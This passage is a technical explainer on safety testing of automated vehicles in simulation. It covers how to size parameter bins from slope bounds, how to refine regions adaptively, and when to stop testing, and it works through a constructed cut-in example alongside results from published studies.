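Chu and colleagues therefore assume that danger tends to extend into neighboring regions. When searching for new regions, their software picks an untested region next to one of those with the highest *K* with probability α. Otherwise it picks any untested region. This rule uses the two scores separately, requiring *D* to be zero and using *K* to determine where to look. A region's neighbors include diagonal ones, so their number grows from 8 with two parameters to 59,048 with ten.

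In tests of a collision avoidance system for small aircraft, DiCriTest found 172% more critical scenarios than random testing, though it reached only 135 regions compared with 303 for random testing. Region scores are therefore effective for finding failures, but engineers who need full coverage still have to test the low-scoring regions.

### Recording and checking the weights

To choose α, Chu and colleagues used a weighted sum:

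score = 0.5 × critical scenarios + 0.2 × regions covered + 0.1 × distance between scenarios + 0.2 × (1 / similarity of behavior)

Of the six values of α compared, 0.8 scored highest at 0.66, ahead of 1.0 at 0.64. The published scores match the formula if each quantity is scaled from 0 for the lowest of the six results to 1 for the highest. Moving just 0.04 of the weight from critical scenarios to regions covered would put α = 1.0 first. Leaving out α = 0 would do the same, because its results set the ends of two of the scales.

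A short procedure can reveal this kind of fragility:

1. Record each original score with its unit, its scaling and the reason for including it. Remove scores that largely repeat another.
2. Choose the rule and the weights before calculating any bin widths, and record who chose them and why.
3. Recalculate the results over the full range of weights that the experts consider reasonable. Repeat this with another scaling and with each score left out in turn.
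4. Check whether the ranking changes, and whether any parameter would get a different resolution.
5. If a resolution changes, use the finer one or improve the score that causes the disagreement.

The fourth step needs both checks because a change in weights can alter how finely a parameter is divided without altering the ranking. In the cut-in illustration, let *w* be the weight of the slope score in the mean. The ranking is the same for every *w* from 0 to 0.71: gap, closing speed, braking, reaction time. Over that range, however, the score for braking rises from 0.03 to 0.63. If engineers finely divided every parameter that scored above 0.3, they would do so for braking only when *w* exceeded about 0.32.

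Engineers can compare two rankings with Savage scores, which *Discrepancy measures for sensitivity analysis* (2022) uses to give the top ranks more influence. With four parameters, the scores from first to last are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. The correlation between the slope and variance rankings is 0.40 with ordinary ranks but only 0.09 with Savage scores, because the two rankings disagree about which parameter comes first. Savage scores are less suitable for deciding which parameters to test coarsely, because that decision depends on the bottom of the ranking, where they give disagreements the least weight.

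## Turning criticality into bin widths

Standards do not specify how wide bins should be. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, requires well-defined coverage of the operating conditions. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), the specification leaves the boundaries between bins to more specific standards or, where none exist, to expert judgment. ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction, requires scenario-based testing, but Birkemeyer and Schaefer point out that it lacks details on how to select the scenarios. Engineers who know the slope bounds can calculate the widths instead.

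### The basic rule

In a bin of width *w*ᵢ, no value is more than *w*ᵢ/2 from the center. If engineers test the center of a bin combination, the slope bounds *L*ᵢ therefore guarantee that the safety measure *M* everywhere else in it satisfies

*M* ≥ *M*(center) − (*L*₁*w*₁/2 + … + *L*ₖ*w*ₖ/2)

Suppose the test at the center leaves a margin of at least ε. The whole bin combination is then safe if

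*L*₁*w*₁/2 + … + *L*ₖ*w*ₖ/2 ≤ ε

This rule would have exposed the problem in the first constructed illustration, where 10 m bins hid every collision at gaps below 13.3 m. The slope for the gap is 1, so a test has to end with at least 5 m to spare to prove a 10 m bin safe, but the test at 15 m had only 1.7 m.

Other verification methods use the same reasoning. As *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) explains, the tool DryVR bounds how far apart two simulated trajectories can drift over time, so that a finite number of simulations can certify all the trajectories near them. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that such guarantees are either deterministic or hold with a certain confidence, depending on how engineers collect the data. Testing the center of every bin gives a deterministic guarantee because every point is close enough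 to a test. Random tests might leave some points too far from any test, so the guarantee holds only with a certain confidence.

Many sets of widths satisfy the rule, and engineers want the one with the fewest bin combinations. If parameter *i* has the range *R*ᵢ, the number of combinations is

*N* = (*R*₁/*w*₁) × … × (*R*ₖ/*w*ₖ)

The ranges are fixed, so *N* is smallest when the product of the widths is largest. Each parameter uses up a share *L*ᵢ*w*ᵢ/2 of the margin, and the shares can add up to at most ε. The product of several numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal (2 × 2 is more than 1 × 3, for example). Each parameter should therefore get the share ε/*k*, which gives the width *w*ᵢ = 2ε/(*kL*ᵢ) and the bin count

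*n*ᵢ = *k* × *L*ᵢ × *R*ᵢ / (2ε)

The number of bins is thus proportional to the slope bound times the range, *L*ᵢ*R*ᵢ. Stefani and colleagues left open how to convert criticality into bin size. This formula does so if engineers use *L*ᵢ*R*ᵢ as the criticality score.

In the constructed cut-in illustration, suppose engineers choose ε = 4 m. With four parameters, each bin count is half of *L*ᵢ*R*ᵢ in meters, rounded up:

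| Parameter | Slope bound × range | Bins | Bin width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 60 m | 30 | 2 m |
| Closing speed | 85.5 m | 43 | 0.35 m/s |
| Braking | 75 m | 38 | 0.16 m/s² |
| Reaction time | 6 m | 3 | 0.13 s |

This makes 30 × 43 × 38 × 3 = 147,060 combinations, which take 41 hours at one second per test. Giving every parameter the 43 bins that closing speed needs would make 3,418,801 combinations, which would take 40 days. Most of the saving comes from reaction time, which needs only 3 bins.

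With four parameters, halving ε doubles each parameter's bin count and so multiplies the number of combinations by about 2⁴ = 16. Adding a parameter also narrows the bins of the others, because all the parameters share the same margin.

If a system has several safety requirements, each one needs its own slope bounds. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) presents a method for tuning vehicle controllers that assumes a separate Lipschitz constant, or slope bound, for each safety function. Engineers can calculate the bin widths for each requirement and use the narrowest width for each parameter.

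### Different widths in different regions

In the illustration, braking has a slope of up to 12.5 m per m/s² at a closing speed of 15 m/s, but at most 1.4 at speeds up to 5 m/s. Engineers can therefore divide the space into regions and apply the formula to each one with local slope bounds. With ε still at 4 m, three regions give these bin counts:

| Closing speed | Gap | Speed | Braking | Reaction time | Combinations |
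|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m/s | 30 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 900 |
| 5–10 m/s | 30 | 11 | 17 | 2 | 11,220 |
| 10–15 m/s | 30 | 15 | 38 | 3 | 51,300 |

The total is 63,420 combinations, less than half the original number. The slowest third of the range needs 900, compared with about 49,000 at the original widths. Splitting each region again at a braking deceleration of 6 m/s² reduces the total to 36,930.

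Even these bins are narrower than necessary where the vehicle has plenty of room. In the illustration, a test with a gap of 45 m, a closing speed of 2.5 m/s, and average reaction and braking leaves a margin of 43 m. By the local slope bounds, the margin can be at most 36 m smaller at any gap from 20 to 70 m and any closing speed up to 5 m/s, so this one test would prove the entire region safe. But engineers do not know the margins before they test, so they can only widen the bins as results come in.

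A single test can replace hundreds only if the slope bounds hold for the real vehicle, and a sudden software failure would violate them.

### Undecided bins and when to stop

In the illustration, if the test at the center of a bin combination leaves a margin of at least 4 m, the whole combination is safe. If the margin is below −4 m, every point in the combination ends in a collision. Between −4 and 4 m, the center test does not show whether the rest of the combination is safe. A negative margin in this range is still a failure that engineers have to deal with, but they do not know how much of the combination it affects.

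About 6% of the 147,060 combinations in the illustration, or roughly 9,000, would be undecided. They lie along the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. Engineers can split them further, which adds fewer combinations than using narrower bins everywhere.

In *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tu, Suo and colleagues also aim to divide the parameter space into safe, unsafe and unknown regions. They object that bins scale poorly to many parameters and cannot describe regions of arbitrary shape. The undecided combinations in the illustration are an example of the second problem, because rectangular bins can only approximate a curved boundary.

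Engineers also need a rule for when to stop testing. *A Concept of Scenario Space Exploration with Criticality Coverage Guarantees* (Hungar, 2020) derives a coverage criterion from assumptions about how the automated system works internally and how to express the safety of a traffic situation mathematically. A simulation procedure explores the scenario space and stops when its tests satisfy the criterion. Hungar shows that, if some additional conditions hold, these tests are sufficient to assert that the system is safe.

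The bin-width rule has a similar structure. The slope bounds are assumptions about the system, *M* expresses safety mathematically, and testing can stop when the center test of every combination has a margin of at least ε. Both guarantees are conditional, so if an assumption is false, satisfying the criterion proves nothing about untested scenarios. Hungar's guarantee also does not cover whether the simulation results are valid. If the simulated brakes are better than the real ones, the system can still crash on the road after complete coverage in simulation.

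Hungar's *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage* later added a concept for a procedure that reaches the required coverage. The procedure was still being implemented and tested in 2021, so neither paper shows how many simulations a real vehicle would need.

### Estimating the slope bounds

With a simulator, engineers have to estimate the slope bounds from test runs. The obvious estimate is the steepest slope between any two runs, where the slope is the difference in outcome divided by the distance between the parameter values.

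*Plausible Inference with a Plausible Lipschitz Constant* (Keslin, Apley and Nelson, 2024) explains that this is only a lower limit, because the outcome may change more steeply between the tested points.

Randomness in the simulation causes the opposite error. In the illustration, suppose chance can change the remaining gap by 0.5 m in either direction. Two runs whose initial gaps differ by 0.1 m could give an estimated slope of 11 when the true slope is 1. The possible error grows as the initial gaps get closer together.

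Keslin and colleagues solve the second problem by looking for the smallest slope limit compatible with all the results, given their statistical error. The estimate approaches the true maximum as tests accumulate across the whole space. At a 95% confidence level, it has at most a 5% chance of being too high.

Engineers can be 95% sure that the steepest slope is at least as large as the estimate, but to set test resolution they need to know that it is no larger. Keslin and colleagues mention a 1996 method by Wood and Zhang that provides an upper limit, but it is valid only for large samples and outcomes without random noise.

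If the slope estimate is too low, an unsafe bin can look safe. In the illustration, engineers who sample ten random points have about a 24% chance of finding no slope for braking steeper than 3 m per m/s². The formula then gives braking 9 bins instead of 38.

One of the resulting combinations has gaps of 46 to 48 m, the highest closing speeds, the weakest braking and the slowest reactions. The test at its center leaves 4.6 m to spare, so the engineers would declare the whole combination safe. But at a gap of 46 m and the worst value of every other parameter, the vehicle needs 48 m and crashes.

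Engineers can reduce this risk by deriving slope bounds from physics where possible, which requires no sampling. In the illustration, for example, the slope for reaction time cannot exceed the highest closing speed. Engineers can also multiply their estimates by a safety factor, but doubling all four slope bounds would require about 16 times as many tests.

A third option is to start with an estimate of the slope bound that is certainly too high and lower it gradually. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) recommends this for systems that learn their own safe limits by trying out actions. If the value is too high, such a system stops exploring early, with a smaller safe region and more uncertainty, so the paper suggests lowering it until the system finds "a reasonable solution". Testers should be stricter and lower the bound only when they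 have evidence for it, because reaching a manageable number of tests doesn't show that the bound is correct.

### Criticality classes with fixed widths

Engineers who have only expert ratings can sort the parameters into classes and assign a fixed number of bins to each class. This is simple, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the bins are narrow enough. If rough slope bounds are available, engineers can check by calculating the margin that a center test would need:

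required margin = *L*₁*R*₁/(2*n*₁) + … + *L*ₖ*R*ₖ/(2*n*ₖ)

In the illustration, suppose parameters of high, medium and low criticality get 20, 10 and 3 bins. Engineers who classify by slope bound would rate reaction time as low and everything else as high. They would have 24,000 combinations, and a test would have to leave a margin of 6.5 m to prove its combination safe. Engineers who classify by share of variance might rate the gap as high, closing speed as medium, and braking and reaction time as low. They would have 1,800 combinations but need a margin of 19.3 m, of which braking alone accounts for 12.5 m.

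By the same check, center tests could prove only 8 of the illustration's original 18 combinations safe, even with local slope bounds, because each combination includes the full ranges of braking and reaction time.

A standard bin count can also be too high for a narrow range. When Stefani and colleagues checked whether their aircraft data matched the expected distribution, they used 100 bins for most parameters but only 20 for the speed of the other aircraft, which varied little. Their statistical test needs at least five expected data points per bin, and 100 bins would have left some with fewer. That requirement concerns the amount of data, so the best bins for checking a distribution may not be the best for finding failures. Clustering recorded traffic with k-means has a similar limitation, because it sets intervals by how often values occur, not by how the outcome changes.

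### Testing only the worst corner

Engineers do not need slope bounds if they know whether increasing each parameter makes the situation harder or easier. In the illustration, a shorter gap, a higher closing speed, a slower reaction and weaker braking always reduce *M*. The most dangerous point of any bin combination is therefore the corner where all four parameters have their worst values. If the vehicle passes there, it passes everywhere in the combination. Testing the worst corners of the original 18 combinations proves 12 of them safe, compared with 8 for center tests.

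Engineers can also combine the two approaches. If they trust the direction of the effect only for braking and reaction time, they can run every test with the weakest braking and slowest reaction, and use slope bounds to set bin widths for the gap and closing speed. Only two parameters then share the 4 m margin, so 15 × 22 = 330 combinations are enough. But when the vehicle fails one of these tests, engineers do not learn how much braking would have prevented the collision.

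Li, Sifakis and colleagues developed a method of this kind in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. In their scenario, an automated vehicle has to cross or join a road while another vehicle with priority approaches and a third blocks the road beyond the junction. The scenario is hardest when the approaching vehicle is travelling at the speed limit and the one beyond the junction is stationary. Li and colleagues use the automated vehicle's acceleration and braking to calculate the shortest distances to both vehicles at which it can still cross or join safely. If it passes the test at these distances, it should also pass at all longer ones.

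Both lower and higher initial speeds can make a situation more critical, because a slower automated vehicle takes longer to reach the junction and a faster one needs more room to stop beyond it. Li and colleagues therefore divide the speed range into intervals. For each interval, they use the lowest speed to set the distance to the approaching vehicle and the highest to set the distance to the stationary vehicle. These distances are safe for every speed in the interval, but they exclude some situations that are also safe, and narrower intervals exclude fewer of them.

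All of this assumes that a vehicle that passes a hard test will also pass easier ones, a property Li and colleagues call rationality. Five of the eight openly available autopilots they tested had safety failures in tests that were easier than ones they had passed, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% in the affected types of scenario. The five included all four autopilots that use AI for the entire driving task.

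Seven of the eight also braked inconsistently. The autopilot Apollo needed 26 m more to stop from 27.5 m/s when it started braking at that speed than when it had started braking at 30 m/s. A successful stop from a high speed therefore does not prove that the vehicle can stop from a lower one.

The physics alone thus does not justify testing only the worst corners, because the vehicle's software may not respond in the same direction. For example, a car that detects a wet road might slow down early and be safer there than on a dry one. Engineers can check the assumption that the corners are the worst cases by running some easier tests in each region. A single failure in these tests would disprove it and cast doubt on any slope bounds for that region.

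### Combinations and categories

Covering only pairs or groups of three bins also saves tests. With the bin counts calculated for the illustration, covering every pair takes at least 43 × 38 = 1,634 tests, and covering every group of three takes at least 49,020. However, the nearest test to an untested combination may be many bins away, so the margin guarantee no longer applies.

Arab and colleagues use this kind of coverage only for influential factors and add tests where they expect more information. Their plan includes tests at both edges of every bin, tests for each known type of malfunction, and repeated tests in the combinations they want to track. To estimate the success rate in one combination to within an error *e*, with probability 1 − δ, they need

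*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2*e*²)

independent tests. For an error of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 185 tests. The formula applies to each combination separately. To be 95% confident about all 18 of the illustration's original combinations at once, engineers would need about 329 tests in each.

In their simulations of a T-junction, a coarse grid of 25 runs showed the same three main regions as a fine grid of 1,165 runs, from fully avoidable to unavoidable collisions, but its critical time to collision was off by up to 0.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 m in that time.

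Criticality has no slope along a categorical parameter, such as the type of vehicle that cuts in. The result for a truck does not limit the result for a motorcycle, so engineers must test each category. Including three vehicle types in the illustration would triple the number of combinations to 441,180, and each type would need its own slope bounds.

*SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, by Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues, defines a semi-concrete scenario as one with a fixed value for every categorical parameter and a range for every continuous one. Software selects these scenarios so that every category, or every pair of categories, occurs at least once. It then draws random values for the continuous parameters, either from the full range or from three smaller ranges that experts defined. When it uses the smaller ranges, it covers them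 and their pairs as it does categories.

Birkemeyer and colleagues compared this with the usual method, in which experts choose one fixed value for each smaller range. They tested a simulated adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, and counted how many of 50 deliberately faulty versions each test suite detected. They repeated the random sampling ten times.

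| Method | Tests covering single values | Compared with fixed values | Tests covering pairs | Compared with fixed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | 7 | – | 80 | – |
| Random, full range | 5 | Better (*p* = 0.042) | 30 | No difference (*p* = 1.0) |
| Random, smaller ranges | 7 | Possibly better (*p* = 0.069) | 80 | Better (*p* < 0.005) |

In the pair tests, random values from the full range were as effective as fixed values, with fewer than half as many tests. Birkemeyer and colleagues explain that a fixed value cannot represent its range in every situation, because a speed that is typical on a straight road may be extreme in a sharp bend. They also drew new values whenever no object appeared in front of the sensor within ten seconds, but this clearly helped only the smallest test suite. The study covers one driver assistance system with artificial faults, so the results may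 not apply to a fully automated vehicle.

Random values make it harder to prove that a bin is safe. A random test may lie at one corner of a bin combination, a full bin width from the opposite corner in each parameter, while a test at the center is only half a bin width from any corner. In the illustration, the required margin would double from 4 to 8 m. Engineers can test the centers for the proof and add random tests to look for failures that violate the slope bounds.

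### When the budget is too small

Solving the bin-count formula for the margin shows what a budget of *N* tests can achieve:

ε = (*k*/2) × (*L*₁*R*₁ × … × *L*ₖ*R*ₖ / *N*)^(1/*k*)

For 10,000 tests in the illustration, the required margin is 7.8 m. After rounding, engineers could use 15 bins for the gap, 18 each for closing speed and braking, and 2 for reaction time. This gives 9,720 combinations and a required margin of 8 m. With a fifteenth of the tests, the undecided share of the parameter space rises only from about 6% to about 12%, so it makes sense to start with wide bins and split the undecided ones.

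Engineers should spread the cuts over more than one parameter. Reducing only braking, from 38 bins to 2, also meets the budget, with 7,740 combinations, but raises the required margin to 21.7 m.

Restricting the ODD also reduces the number of tests needed. If a lower top speed kept the closing speed under 10 m/s in the illustration, the regions with local slope bounds would need 12,120 combinations instead of 63,420. The vehicle would be less useful, but the tests would cover everything it is still allowed to do.

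If the budget is still too small, engineers can report how much they have verified. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) calculates the volume of the scenario space by multiplying the ranges of all continuous parameters by the number of values of each discrete one. Coverage is the verified volume divided by this total.

This figure can be misleading on its own. In the illustration, the 900 tests at closing speeds up to 5 m/s all leave a gap of at least 5.8 m, so they verify a third of the volume. They also represent 80% of cut-ins under the invented traffic shares. Yet no collision is possible in that region if the vehicle reacts and brakes within the specified ranges. Engineers could raise the figure to two thirds by extending the speed range to include cars that pull away at up to 15 m/s and verifying those easy cases too. A report of partial coverage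 should therefore list the untested regions and their criticality, and engineers with a limited budget should first test the regions where collisions are possible.

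## Refining the resolution while tests run

Engineers who set fixed bin widths in advance have to make them narrow enough for the worst case. Adaptive refinement starts with a few large regions and divides them as results come in:

1. Run a first set of tests spread across the whole parameter space.
2. Score each region by how dangerous its results were and how uncertain the rest of the region still is.
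3. Split the region with the highest score, or add tests there.
4. Update the scores and repeat until a stopping rule applies.

In the constructed cut-in example, suppose engineers run every test with the weakest braking (3 m/s²) and the slowest reaction (0.7 s), so only the gap and the closing speed vary. They test the center of each region and use local slope bounds to calculate the margin needed there to prove the whole region safe. If the test result falls short of that margin, they halve the region along the parameter whose slope bound times width is larger.

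| Test | Gap | Closing speed | Remaining gap *M* | Margin needed | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10–70 m | 0–15 m/s | 25.4 m | 72.8 m | Undecided |
| 2 | 10–70 m | 0–7.5 m/s | 35.0 m | 42.0 m | Undecided |
| 3 | 10–70 m | 7.5–15 m/s | 11.0 m | 51.4 m | Undecided |
| 4 | 40–70 m | 0–7.5 m/s | 50.0 m | 27.0 m | Safe |
| 5 | 10–40 m | 0–7.5 m/s | 20.0 m | 27.0 m | Undecided |
| 6 | 40–70 m | 7.5–15 m/s | 26.0 m | 36.4 m | Undecided |
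| 7 | 10–40 m | 7.5–15 m/s | −4.0 m | 36.4 m | Undecided |

Splitting the regions from tests 5 and 6 takes four more tests, two of which prove their regions safe. After 11 tests, the engineers have proved half of the parameter space safe. Proving the same half safe with the fixed widths calculated earlier would take about 165 of the 330 tests. All the collisions are in the other half, where the engineers continue splitting.

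### Splitting regions with a tree: the battery study

Without slope bounds, engineers need another way to choose which region to split. Many methods record the splits as a tree, in which the whole space is the root and each split adds two branches. In *Testing a Battery Management System via Criticality-Based Rare Event Simulation*, Grujic, Henning and colleagues compared four such methods with random sampling on a simulated charging system for a car battery.

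The system's two parameters are the surrounding temperature, from −5 to 40 °C, and the maximum available current, from 10 to 100 A. The battery must charge within 7.2 hours and must not get hotter than 51 °C. Each run starts with an empty battery at 20 °C and ends when the battery is 95% full or after nine hours.

Higher values of the safety measure mean more danger. It takes the worse of two scores, each capped at 1:

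time score = charging time in hours / 9

temperature score = (battery temperature in °C + 5) / 68.75

A run counts as critical if its criticality is 0.8 or higher. For charging time, a value of 0.8 corresponds exactly to the 7.2-hour limit. For temperature, it corresponds to 50 °C, which is one degree stricter than the requirement. Grujic and colleagues decided against a weighted sum because it can hide a failure.

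Each method had 4,000 simulations:

| Method | Which region it explores next | Critical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Any | 29.4 on average |
| Hierarchical optimistic optimization (HOO) | High average score, few tests or large size | 422 to 2,132 |
| Parallel optimistic optimization (POO) | As HOO, with several settings at once | 787 to 2,023 |
| Simultaneous optimistic optimization (SOO) | Highest score among regions of similar size | 3,163 to 3,177 |
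| Deterministic optimistic optimization (DOO) | High score at the center or large size | 3,641 to 3,985 |

These methods are "optimistic" because they assume that a region may contain a higher score than any test there has shown. HOO gives each region the value

*U* = average score + √(2 ln *N* / *T*) + *νρ*ʰ

*N* is the total number of tests, *T* the number in the region and *h* the number of splits that produced it. Engineers choose *ν* and *ρ* to reflect how quickly the outcome can change within a region. Grujic and colleagues tried ten values of *ρ*, and tests using the best value found five times as many critical runs as tests using the worst.

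The middle term makes HOO return to regions it has tested less. After 4,000 tests, it adds 1.29 to the value of a region with 10 tests but only 0.13 to one with 1,000. DOO omits this term because the simulation always gives the same result for the same parameters. DOO adds only the size term to the score at the region's center.

DOO found the most critical runs, but its results were not the most useful because its tests crowded near the maximum score. They left the edge of the dangerous region almost unexplored, so engineers could not tell how large the region was. The crowding follows from the formula. Suppose *ν* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.3, and one region's center has a score of 1. Another region, two splits deep, has a center score of 0.85, so it is also critical. Its value is 0.85 + 0.3² = 0.94, so DOO does not split it while any region with a score of 1 remains.

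HOO, POO and SOO found fewer critical runs but showed the shape of the dangerous region well enough. SOO may be the best compromise here because it found almost 3,200 critical runs and doesn't require guessing *ρ*. The dangerous region was in the corner with the highest temperatures and currents, so testing the extremes would also have found it, but would not have shown its size.

### Matching the rule to the aim

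The number of critical runs is a poor measure of success unless engineers only want many examples of failure. They may have three different aims, and each calls for a different refinement rule:

| Aim | Where to test next |
|---|---|
| Find the worst case | Where the highest danger is still possible |
| Find all dangerous regions | Where results are dangerous or tests are sparse |
| Map the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions | Where the predicted outcome is close to the pass limit and uncertain |

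DOO suits the search for the worst case. To set test resolution, engineers mainly need to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, because wide bins there mix the two. They also need to find all the dangerous regions, since they cannot map the boundary of a region they have not found.

### Mapping the boundary

Tu and colleagues map the boundary without using bins. Their method, GUARD, fits a Gaussian process, the surrogate that also estimates its own uncertainty. It works as follows:

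1. Run 200 tests, each at the point where the prediction is most uncertain.
2. Run each further test where 0.5*σ* − |*μ* − *γ*| is largest. Here *μ* is the predicted outcome, *σ* its standard deviation and *γ* the pass limit.
3. Add each result to the model, and every 50 tests re-estimate how quickly the outcome changes with each parameter.
4. After 1,000 tests, label a point "pass" or "fail" if the model gives that result a probability of at least 70%. Label all other points "unknown".

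In the constructed cut-in illustration, the pass limit is a remaining gap of 0 m. Suppose the model predicts −20 m at one point, with a standard deviation of 6 m, and 1 m at another, with a standard deviation of 2 m. The formula gives −17 for the first point and 0 for the second. GUARD would test the second point, because the model's prediction already shows that the first is almost certainly a crash.

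Tu and colleagues tested a motion planner in ten scenarios with five parameters each, including several kinds of cut-in. The planner had to stay at least 1 m from other vehicles. They compared GUARD with a grid of four values per parameter and used a much finer grid to approximate the true results. Coverage in their study means the share of the parameter space labeled "pass" or "fail".

| | GUARD | Grid |
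|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 94.3% | 87.7% |
| Share of all failures labeled "fail" | 58.9% | 25.0% |
| Share of the "pass" region that was unsafe | 5.9% | 18.9% |

GUARD was clearly better, but it still failed to identify about two fifths of the failures, despite its high coverage. Engineers can require a probability above 70%, which makes the labels more reliable but the unknown region larger. The grid did well with one or two parameters but fell behind as the number of parameters grew.

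Rules that search for the worst case did almost as well as the boundary rule in the same model, labeling 49% to 52% of failures correctly. Tu and colleagues suspect that the dangerous regions were so small that even severe failures were close to a boundary. GUARD assumes that the outcome changes smoothly and does not handle categories such as vehicle type.

### Partitions with a probabilistic guarantee

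A Gaussian process gives probabilities that are only as good as the model. Li, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *QUANTIVA*, also use a model of the outcome but measure its error with fresh tests. For each region, their method follows these steps:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the safety measure from the parameters.
2. Run random tests and record the largest difference *λ* between the prediction and the simulation.
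3. Use verification software to check whether the prediction minus *λ* stays above the safety limit throughout the region.
4. If it does not, add tests where the network is least accurate or predicts extreme results, as well as at random, and retrain it.
5. If six rounds are not enough, halve the region along the parameter that most influences the prediction, and start again in each half.

The number of random tests *K* in step 2 must satisfy

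*K* ≥ (2/*ε*) × (ln(1/*η*) + 1)

With *ε* = 0.01 and *η* = 0.001, this comes to 1,582 tests. Engineers can then be 99.9% confident that the prediction is off by more than *λ* in at most 1% of the region. The number of tests does not depend on the number of parameters, although a network with more parameters may be less accurate and produce a larger *λ*.

Each region gets one of three labels: the stronger safe label if the check in step 3 succeeded, the weaker safe label if the check failed but no test found a violation, or "unsafe", with the failed tests as evidence. Li and colleagues applied the method to Interfuser, an AI driving system, in nine scenarios with up to 12 parameters, eight of which described the weather. The vehicle had to stay at least 0.2 m from other road users. Five scenarios received one of the two safe labels, in some cases after splitting, and four were labelled unsafe.

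Splitting helped most where the system behaved inconsistently. In one emergency-braking scenario, halving the range of the sun's altitude reduced *λ* from 8.21 m to 1.32 m in one half. The large error in this scenario also revealed that Interfuser sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for a distant red light. A search for collisions would probably have missed this fault because stopping made the vehicle look safer.

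Li and colleagues then spent up to 14 days searching four of the scenarios for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most dangerous tests. The search found none in the two scenarios that had the strongest label throughout. In a scenario with the weaker label, 6 of 3,150 tests failed, all outside the part with the stronger label. This is compatible with the guarantee, which allows failures in up to 1% of the region. The simulations needed for the guarantee took an average of 390 hours per scenario.

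### Finding every dangerous region

A search that concentrates on the first failure it finds may miss others. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, tested a motion planner that follows or overtakes a slower car. They first ran a grid of 11 values each for the speed of one car, the speed of the other, and the initial distance between them. The 1,331 runs revealed two groups of failures, of 52 and 56 runs. In one group the car left the road, and in the other the planner found no solution.

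The researchers then used Bayesian optimization, which fits a Gaussian process to the results and uses its predictions to choose each test. Each search began with 15 tests and could run up to 150. One rule, probability of improvement, picks the point most likely to exceed the worst result so far. When the safety measure was the car's sideways movement, this rule missed one of the two groups in 5 of 10 searches. Another rule, Thompson sampling, draws a random function that fits the results so far and tests its maximum. Its choices vary more from test to test, and it found both groups in every search.

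Awasthi and colleagues conclude that the method needs a tenth of the simulations or fewer. But they compare the number of tests needed to find one example of each failure with the size of the full grid. Picking grid points at random would have found both groups after about 37 tests on average, so this case does not show that an elaborate search was necessary.

With six parameters and a grid of 19,800 runs, Thompson sampling based on sideways movement quickly found cases in which the car left the road. It did poorly at finding the smaller group of cases in which the planner found no solution. The number of tests needed to find these varied widely, and one search took 472. Alternating between two safety measures, sideways movement and whether the planner found a solution, made this search faster and more reliable.

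*LAMBDA* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a tree method designed to find all dangerous regions. The method places each split between groups of high and low results instead of always halving a range. Its predecessor, LaMCTS, gave a region a bonus for having few tests, so a large region with six tests got the same bonus as a small one with six. LAMBDA bases the bonus on the density of tests, so the large region gets a higher one. It also gives less weight to results from densely tested areas and explores several regions at once.

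The team scored each method with F2, which combines the share of the dangerous area that the method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to the share found. On an artificial function with two parameters and four dangerous regions, LaMCTS got stuck in one region and scored about 0.25. LAMBDA reached 0.95 after 1,500 tests, while random sampling needed about 50,000. With five parameters, LAMBDA averaged 0.98 after 50,000 tests, and the team estimated that random sampling would need 300 million to match it.

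The advantage was much smaller in a driving simulation. The car ahead braked to a stop while another car approached from behind in the next lane, so both braking and swerving could be dangerous. LAMBDA averaged 0.96 after 5,000 tests, but random sampling also exceeded 0.9. The team attributes the small difference to the dangerous regions being large and almost connected. Adaptive search helps most when these regions are small and far apart, but engineers usually do not know in advance whether they are.

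Tests with very different parameter values can reveal the same kind of failure. Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, therefore compared collisions by the angles between the two vehicles at their closest moment. They used a genetic algorithm that keeps the most dangerous example of each kind. The three parameters were the two vehicles' entry times and the other vehicle's speed. Each search evaluated 500 candidates over 60 generations, and they repeated it ten times.

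In a representative search at an intersection, the method found four types of collision. A version that compared parameter values found six dangerous scenarios of only two types. At a roundabout, the method found three types and the other version found two. The automated vehicle followed a fixed path at a constant 5 m/s in these simulations, so the study tested the search method and not how a vehicle reacts to danger.

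### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget, but engineers who stop when it runs out don't know what remains undiscovered. Awasthi and colleagues also stopped once they had found an example of each failure group from the grid, but engineers can use this rule only if they have already run the grid.

Many rules stop testing when new tests add little information. *Design loads for wave impacts* (2025), on ships and other structures at sea, stops when the difference between successive predictions, averaged over several rounds, is small. It warns that poor initial coverage can bias the results, so predictions may settle on a wrong answer. For driving simulations, Cui and colleagues require several conditions to hold together. Over a recent series of tests, coverage must have hardly grown and few or no new types of failure may have appeared. The uncertainty about the failure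 rate must also be small, and no required bin may have an unresolved gap.

*AdaStop* (2026), which concerns tests of neural networks, describes four rules based on the rate of new faults:

- Stop when the estimated rate falls below a threshold that reflects the cost of a test and the value of finding a fault.
- Continue for a set number of tests after the rate first falls below the threshold, in case it rises again.
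- Stop after a set number of tests in a row without a fault.
- Stop only when the upper end of the confidence interval for the rate is below the threshold.

The last rule is the most cautious. With a threshold of 1% and a 95% interval, it requires 381 tests without a fault. But an adaptive search does not choose its tests at random, so their failure rate does not represent that of the whole parameter space. The measured rate will be too high if the search targets the worst case, and too low if the search is stuck in a safe area.

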